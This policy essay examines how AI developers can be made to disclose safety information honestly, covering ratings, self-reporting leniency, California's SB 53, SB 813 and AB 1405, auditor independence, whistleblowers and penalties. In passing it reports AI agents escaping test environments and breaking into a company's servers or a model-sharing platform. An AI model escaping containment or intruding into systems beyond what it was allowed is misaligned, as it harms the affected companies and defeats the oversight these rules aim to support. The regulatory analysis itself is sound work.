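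Judge Bernal's reasoning is less helpful for models that a developer uses only internally, since no customers are comparing them with other products. A state could argue that investors need the information, as California successfully did with emissions. Sending the reports to an agency in confidence might not avoid the problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children, even though the services had to give those assessments only to the Attorney General, on request.

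A presumption of danger raises a constitutional problem mainly if the developer has to announce it. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down compulsory cancer warnings about acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A rule that makes a developer add safeguards to an untested model regulates the developer's conduct, so it should be easier to defend. The rulings on cancer warnings come from one part of the country, and courts reviewing the New York and Illinois laws would not have to follow them.

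### Scoring blanks as zero

Public ratings avoid most of this legal trouble because they don't force anyone to speak. The Ninth Circuit mentioned state-generated estimates as a less burdensome alternative to reports on suppliers' emissions. A rater reads what a developer has published, and the developer submits information only if it wants a better score.

How a rater treats blanks strongly affects whether a developer gains by publishing weak results. Suppose the rater scores ten safety subjects, each out of 100, and a developer publishes results for three, scoring 90 on each. If the rater averages only the published results, the developer gets 90, and publishing a 40 on a fourth subject would lower this to 77.5. If blanks count as zero, the developer starts at 27, and the same 40 raises its score to 31. Counting blanks as zero therefore rewards a developer for publishing any result above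 zero, including weak results that it would gain by withholding if only published results were averaged.

There is some evidence that companies respond to bad ratings. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, found that companies with poor environmental ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did. In AI, the Foundation Model Transparency Index already gives no points for undisclosed items, and several developers have accepted low scores for years. A zero probably does a developer little harm unless customers or officials look at it.

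A gentler option is to list missing information without setting a pass mark, as Reuel and colleagues did with Evaluation Cards. For half of the benchmarks, the tool could fill in less than about 11 per cent of the information it looks for. Among 180 results that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders gave 17 per cent of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers gave none. It is too early to tell whether displaying such gaps leads anyone to fill them.

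Developers can raise their score by answering the easy questions. If a rating gives one point for listing supported languages and one for reporting a biological test with safeguards off, a company will choose the easier point and list its languages. The rater can give the test more weight, but then has to defend the weights. Grading also takes judgment. When Reed and colleagues applied STREAM, two people usually marked each test separately, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could object before the marks became final.

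Scoring silence as zero also fails to distinguish between the reasons for it. A developer that hid an alarming result, one that never ran the test, and one whose model only composes music would all get zero for biological risk. The rater can separate them by accepting "not assessed" and "not applicable" as answers and giving partial credit for each, but then it has to trust the developer's answer.

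## Rules that make candour cheaper and check what is said

Forms and ratings depend on developers answering honestly. Regulators can encourage honesty by reducing the penalty for people who report themselves, and they can check the answers. American aviation and environmental regulators have offered reduced penalties for decades.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier, but that airline had not passed the warning on to others. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, traces the US Aviation Safety Reporting System to a 1974 crash investigation that revealed how little information the industry shared.

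The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots have good reason not to admit mistakes to it. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report to NASA instead. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a public, searchable database.

The reporter also gets limited immunity. If a pilot strays into closed airspace and files a report, and the FAA later identifies the flight from radar records, it can still record a violation but waives the fine or suspension, according to Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a law firm's note. NASA says the waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reports it within 10 days, and the pilot was not guilty of another violation in the previous five years. Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection,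 and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

For a pilot, filing a report is a form of insurance that takes perhaps half an hour. If a suspension would cost $20,000 in lost pay and there is a 5 per cent chance that the FAA noticed the mistake, the waiver is worth $1,000. Pilots therefore have a reason to report mistakes that nobody else may have seen. Without any protection, sending the same form to the FAA would turn a 5 per cent chance of punishment into a near certainty.

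The system has collected more than two million reports. The number of reports has grown many times over since the FAA narrowed the original immunity in 1979, although critics predicted that pilots would stop filing. The system's effect on accidents is harder to establish, because there is no comparable group of pilots without such a system. The reports also can't show how common a mistake is, since people choose whether to file.

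The waiver protects individuals, which limits the parallel with AI. An engineer who accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet has little to fear from California's Attorney General, who can seek penalties only from large developers. The engineer's main worry is being punished by the employer, and a regulator's promise of leniency does not prevent that.

### Companies that report their own violations

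The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers companies a similar bargain. Under its 1995 audit policy, a company can avoid the part of a penalty that reflects how serious the violation was. To qualify, it must find the violation through its own systematic checks, report it within 21 days and fix it, usually within 60. If it finds the violation some other way, that part of the penalty is cut by 75 per cent instead. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule.

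Suppose a factory saved $100,000 by not installing a filter, and the penalty for seriousness is $400,000. If the factory reports itself, it pays only the $100,000 it saved. If it keeps quiet and the EPA finds out, it pays $500,000. It therefore gains by reporting only if the chance of getting caught is above 20 per cent. For a missing form that saved $2,000 and carries a $50,000 penalty, the threshold is about 4 per cent. Unless inspectors are very active, the policy should mainly lead companies to report paperwork violations.

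Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that the violations companies disclosed were typically minor compared with those the EPA discovered itself. The disclosed violations more often concerned reporting and less often emissions.

Inspections also affect how candid companies are. Short and Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement or had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Their *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that had reported themselves. Those companies went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified. But their *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) found that companies were more likely to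 keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely.

California could offer AI developers the same bargain, but waiving its penalties would give them little incentive to accept. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a full waiver is worth at most $100,000 per violation to a developer that sees a 10 per cent chance of getting caught. Private lawsuits are probably the larger worry, so a safe harbour would have to limit how plaintiffs can use a voluntary report in court to change many developers' decisions.

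### When immunity shelters bad conduct

The FAA also has a disclosure programme for airlines. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used it to report that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, but Southwest kept flying the planes for another eight days, on 1,451 flights. The case became public because FAA inspectors took it to Congress. Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million.

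An AI developer could misuse immunity in the same way by reporting a dangerous flaw in a model and continuing to sell the model. The EPA's policy guards against this by requiring a fix, and it excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm. A safe harbour for AI could also protect the report but not the conduct it describes. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, the company could then still sue, using its own logs as evidence.

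These exclusions remove protection for reporting the events the public most needs to hear about. A developer that suspects its model has caused serious harm gains nothing from a leniency scheme that excludes serious harm. Immunity is therefore better suited to near misses and small failures, while serious events need a duty to report and a substantial penalty for failing to report.

### Confidential filing and short first notices

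Confidential filing keeps a report from rivals and attackers without reducing what the developer must report. In California, the public still gets an anonymised yearly summary of incidents.

Anonymity is much harder to provide in AI than in aviation. A report about an unnamed pilot who misread an altitude could be about any of thousands of pilots. Only a few companies develop frontier models. If California's first summary mentioned agents breaking into a platform for sharing AI models, informed readers would think of the Hugging Face breach. The state would have to either leave out the details that make an incident instructive or accept that readers will guess the company.

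In their article for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena argue that the duty to report should depend on how much an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Unexpected behaviour, a security failure or a sign of advanced skill in biology or hacking could each be enough. They would also require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They think state laws could cover many more events because the reports those laws now require are so brief, and they would keep the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures.

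They also suggest requiring only a simple notice at first, with a full account after the emergency or when officials ask, which could also save work. Suppose 100 events a year might matter, a notice takes one hour of staff time, and a full report takes 40. Full reports on every event would take 4,000 hours. Notices for all of them and full reports on the ten that look most serious would take 500 hours, and officials would still hear about every event.

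European cybersecurity law already requires incident reporting in stages. Under the NIS2 directive, companies in important sectors must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. SB 53 requires an initial incident report but no follow-up, although a developer that learns more later "may file an amended report".

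A short notice is useful only if someone can follow it up. Arnold and Llerena want state agencies to have the power to investigate and to refine the reporting rules as they learn which events matter. They also criticise state laws that restrict how agencies share what they learn about internal models, because the federal government is better equipped to handle national security threats. Most of the work is done once a company has written a report, so leaving it unread in a state office wastes that effort.

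They also point out that under the current voluntary system, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than companies that don't. A brief mandatory notice would reduce that disadvantage, because every developer with a similar incident would have to send one.

### Two California laws on auditors

None of these measures shows whether a report is true. In September 2026 California adopted two laws meant to create a group of people who can check reports, but neither law requires an AI developer to hire them.

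SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designation. A company may pay the organisation that assesses it at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an earlier audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

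An early draft offered developers much more. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if an approved body had certified a developer's model, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek an audit, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law removed both incentives.

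The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with state AI law must be registered. Auditors must stay free of financial ties that would impair their judgment, and the public can report misconduct. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year afterwards, but the final version bars this only during the audit. The agency estimated that the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), which analysed a July 2025 draft.

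Newsom shortened both timetables in September. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to carry out its first registry duties by 1 December 2027.

The two laws do little to reveal bad results. An auditor reports to the company that hired it, and neither law appears to require the company to publish the report. The annual report that a verification organisation sends to the state covers its methods and funding, but doesn't have to include its findings. A developer could therefore commission an audit and keep a bad result secret. Unless outsiders know who has had an audit, they can't tell whether a developer that hasn't published one is hiding a bad result or has no result to publish, as with a silent developer in Dye's model. Illinois avoids part of this problem by making audits compulsory.

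Who chooses the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

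SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, but it lets developers choose their auditors. An auditor that expects to lose next year's contract after a harsh report has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. A state office could assign auditors from the registry instead, although it might struggle to find enough of them. Experts who can judge a frontier model are scarce, and many of them have worked, or will work, for a company they might have to audit. After working on the guide to "trust but verify" by Ziosi and colleagues, but before it was published, one contributor moved to the state's Office of Emergency Services, another moved to Anthropic, and one of the guide's advisers moved to OpenAI.

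### What California may require next

Newsom's September order also asked for advice on stronger rules, including whether large developers should have to host verification organisations inside their laboratories. *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he was responding to alarm over AI agents that had escaped test environments, and that the order revived ideas from the bill he vetoed in 2024.

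The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, are not law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of safety incident and need a verified way to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

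Baseline standards would let developers write less of their own legal minimum, and testing during training would cover models that never leave the company. But the public would learn more only if the eventual law also required developers to publish the test results.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a proposal from Anthropic that would require each developer of advanced AI to engage an independent evaluator and give it access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish a review stating whether the redactions were appropriate, whether they mattered, and where it disagreed with the company. It could not reveal confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to publish. METR already does much of this at Anthropic by agreement. A legal duty would extend the practice to companies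 that have not volunteered for outside review.

California could legislate soon, as Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The Assure Act, a bill reported on 7 December, would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

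### Staff who know what was left out

Employees may know about tests that the company did not show its auditor. SB 53 protects some employees who report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting the concern contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

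The main criticism is that few people qualify for protection. The statute defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, traced this definition to late amendments that also dropped contractors. Earlier drafts had covered contractors, all employees and board members. Federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and cover any safety hazard.

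The law protects a covered employee who reports a danger before anyone is hurt, provided that the danger meets the high threshold for catastrophic risk. The San Francisco Public Press overstates the restriction when it reports that most disclosures are protected only after harm has occurred. The harm requirements are part of the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines which employees the law covers.

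Other staff have some protection under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, a general law for employees who report legal violations. A training engineer who discovers that the company has broken its own published framework can therefore report it with some protection. If the same engineer sees a serious danger that involves no legal violation, neither statute clearly protects a report about it.

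Companies feared that broad whistleblower protection would encourage staff to reveal trade secrets or use the law unfairly against them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that the aim was to balance that concern against public safety. The concern has some basis, but it supports limiting who can receive a disclosure, which SB 53 already does. It doesn't justify giving a safety evaluator on staff more protection than a contractor doing the same job.

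SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward beyond their legal fees if they win in court. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that, among frauds at large American companies, employees exposed 41 per cent in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. A share of a $1 million penalty, however, would be a poor reward for risking a career at a frontier developer.

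### A mandate that was rarely enforced

The American duty to disclose clinical trial results has little enforcement behind it, even though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for failing to post results on the public register.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials and found that only 41 per cent had results posted on time. Another 23 per cent had results posted late, and more than a third had none. Compliance wasn't improving, and the FDA had not fined anyone. Drug companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and sponsors with many trials complied more often than those with few, perhaps because they had staff assigned to the task.

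Later evidence is similar. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department checked 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) whose results were due in 2019 or 2020. Researchers had posted results on time for 35 trials, late for 12 and not at all for 25. The NIH had kept funding researchers whose results were missing.

Even mild enforcement seems to help. The FDA had sent private warning letters before it issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) found that most sponsors who received a letter then supplied the missing information. Many had probably neglected the duty without intending to hide anything.

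Sponsors register clinical trials in advance, so researchers could count the missing results. Nobody outside the California government can count any missing internal-use summaries under SB 53.

### How large a penalty has to be

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million. That is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and about 0.0015 per cent for Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. For someone who earns $60,000 a year, the same percentages would mean fines of $120 and 88 cents.

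The EU's AI Act allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $68 billion, the maximum would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum. New York's law allows fines of up to $3 million for a repeat violation, which is still negligible for the largest companies.

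A penalty deters only if its size multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose that hiding a bad test result saves a developer $50 million in delayed sales, and the chance of being caught is 10 per cent. The penalty would have to exceed $500 million to deter this. The EU's maximum would allow a fine that large for a company of Anthropic's size, but under SB 53, California's Attorney General would have to prove 500 separate violations. The law doesn't specify whether each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

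Besides any fine, a lawsuit by the state would bring bad publicity and might frighten large customers. Better detection can also partly replace a larger fine. If auditors and whistleblowers raised the chance of getting caught from 10 to 50 per cent, the penalty needed in the example would fall from $500 million to $100 million.

Large penalties could also make disclosure worse if they applied equally to every duty. A developer that faced a $500 million fine for breaking its own framework would be encouraged to promise as little as possible in it. A legislature could avoid this by reserving the largest fines for false statements and concealed incidents, and by requiring every developer to carry out a minimum set of assessments, whatever its framework says.

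### The designs compared

| Design | Main cost | What it brings out | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity for individuals who report | Some violations go unpunished | Honest mistakes and near misses | Decades of reports in aviation, but no clear measure of the effect on accidents |
| Reduced penalties for companies that report | Lost fines; a risk of sheltering bad conduct | Mostly minor violations, and more of them after inspections | Fairly strong: several statistical studies of the EPA's policy |
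| Confidential filing with a public summary | The public loses detail | Facts that would help rivals or attackers | Mostly theory, with some support from aviation |
| Short notice, then a full report | A little staff time, plus an office able to follow up | Early news of many more events | Common in cybersecurity law, but its effects are little studied |
| Voluntary audits, as under SB 813 | Audit fees; an estimated $5–10 million a year for the auditor registry | Mainly results that developers are happy to share | Untested for AI |
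| Compulsory audits by assigned auditors | Audit fees; wider access to secrets | Bad results as well as good ones | Strong for pollution, from one randomised experiment; untested for AI |
| Whistleblower protection | Possible leaks and lawsuits | Facts that managers have hidden | Moderate, from corporate fraud; rewards seem to matter |
| A duty to publish, rarely enforced | Very little | Many results, often late, with large gaps | Strong, from clinical trials |
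| Large fines | Vaguer promises if they cover a company's own commitments | Fewer false statements and concealed incidents | Mostly theory, though enforcement increased self-reporting to the EPA |
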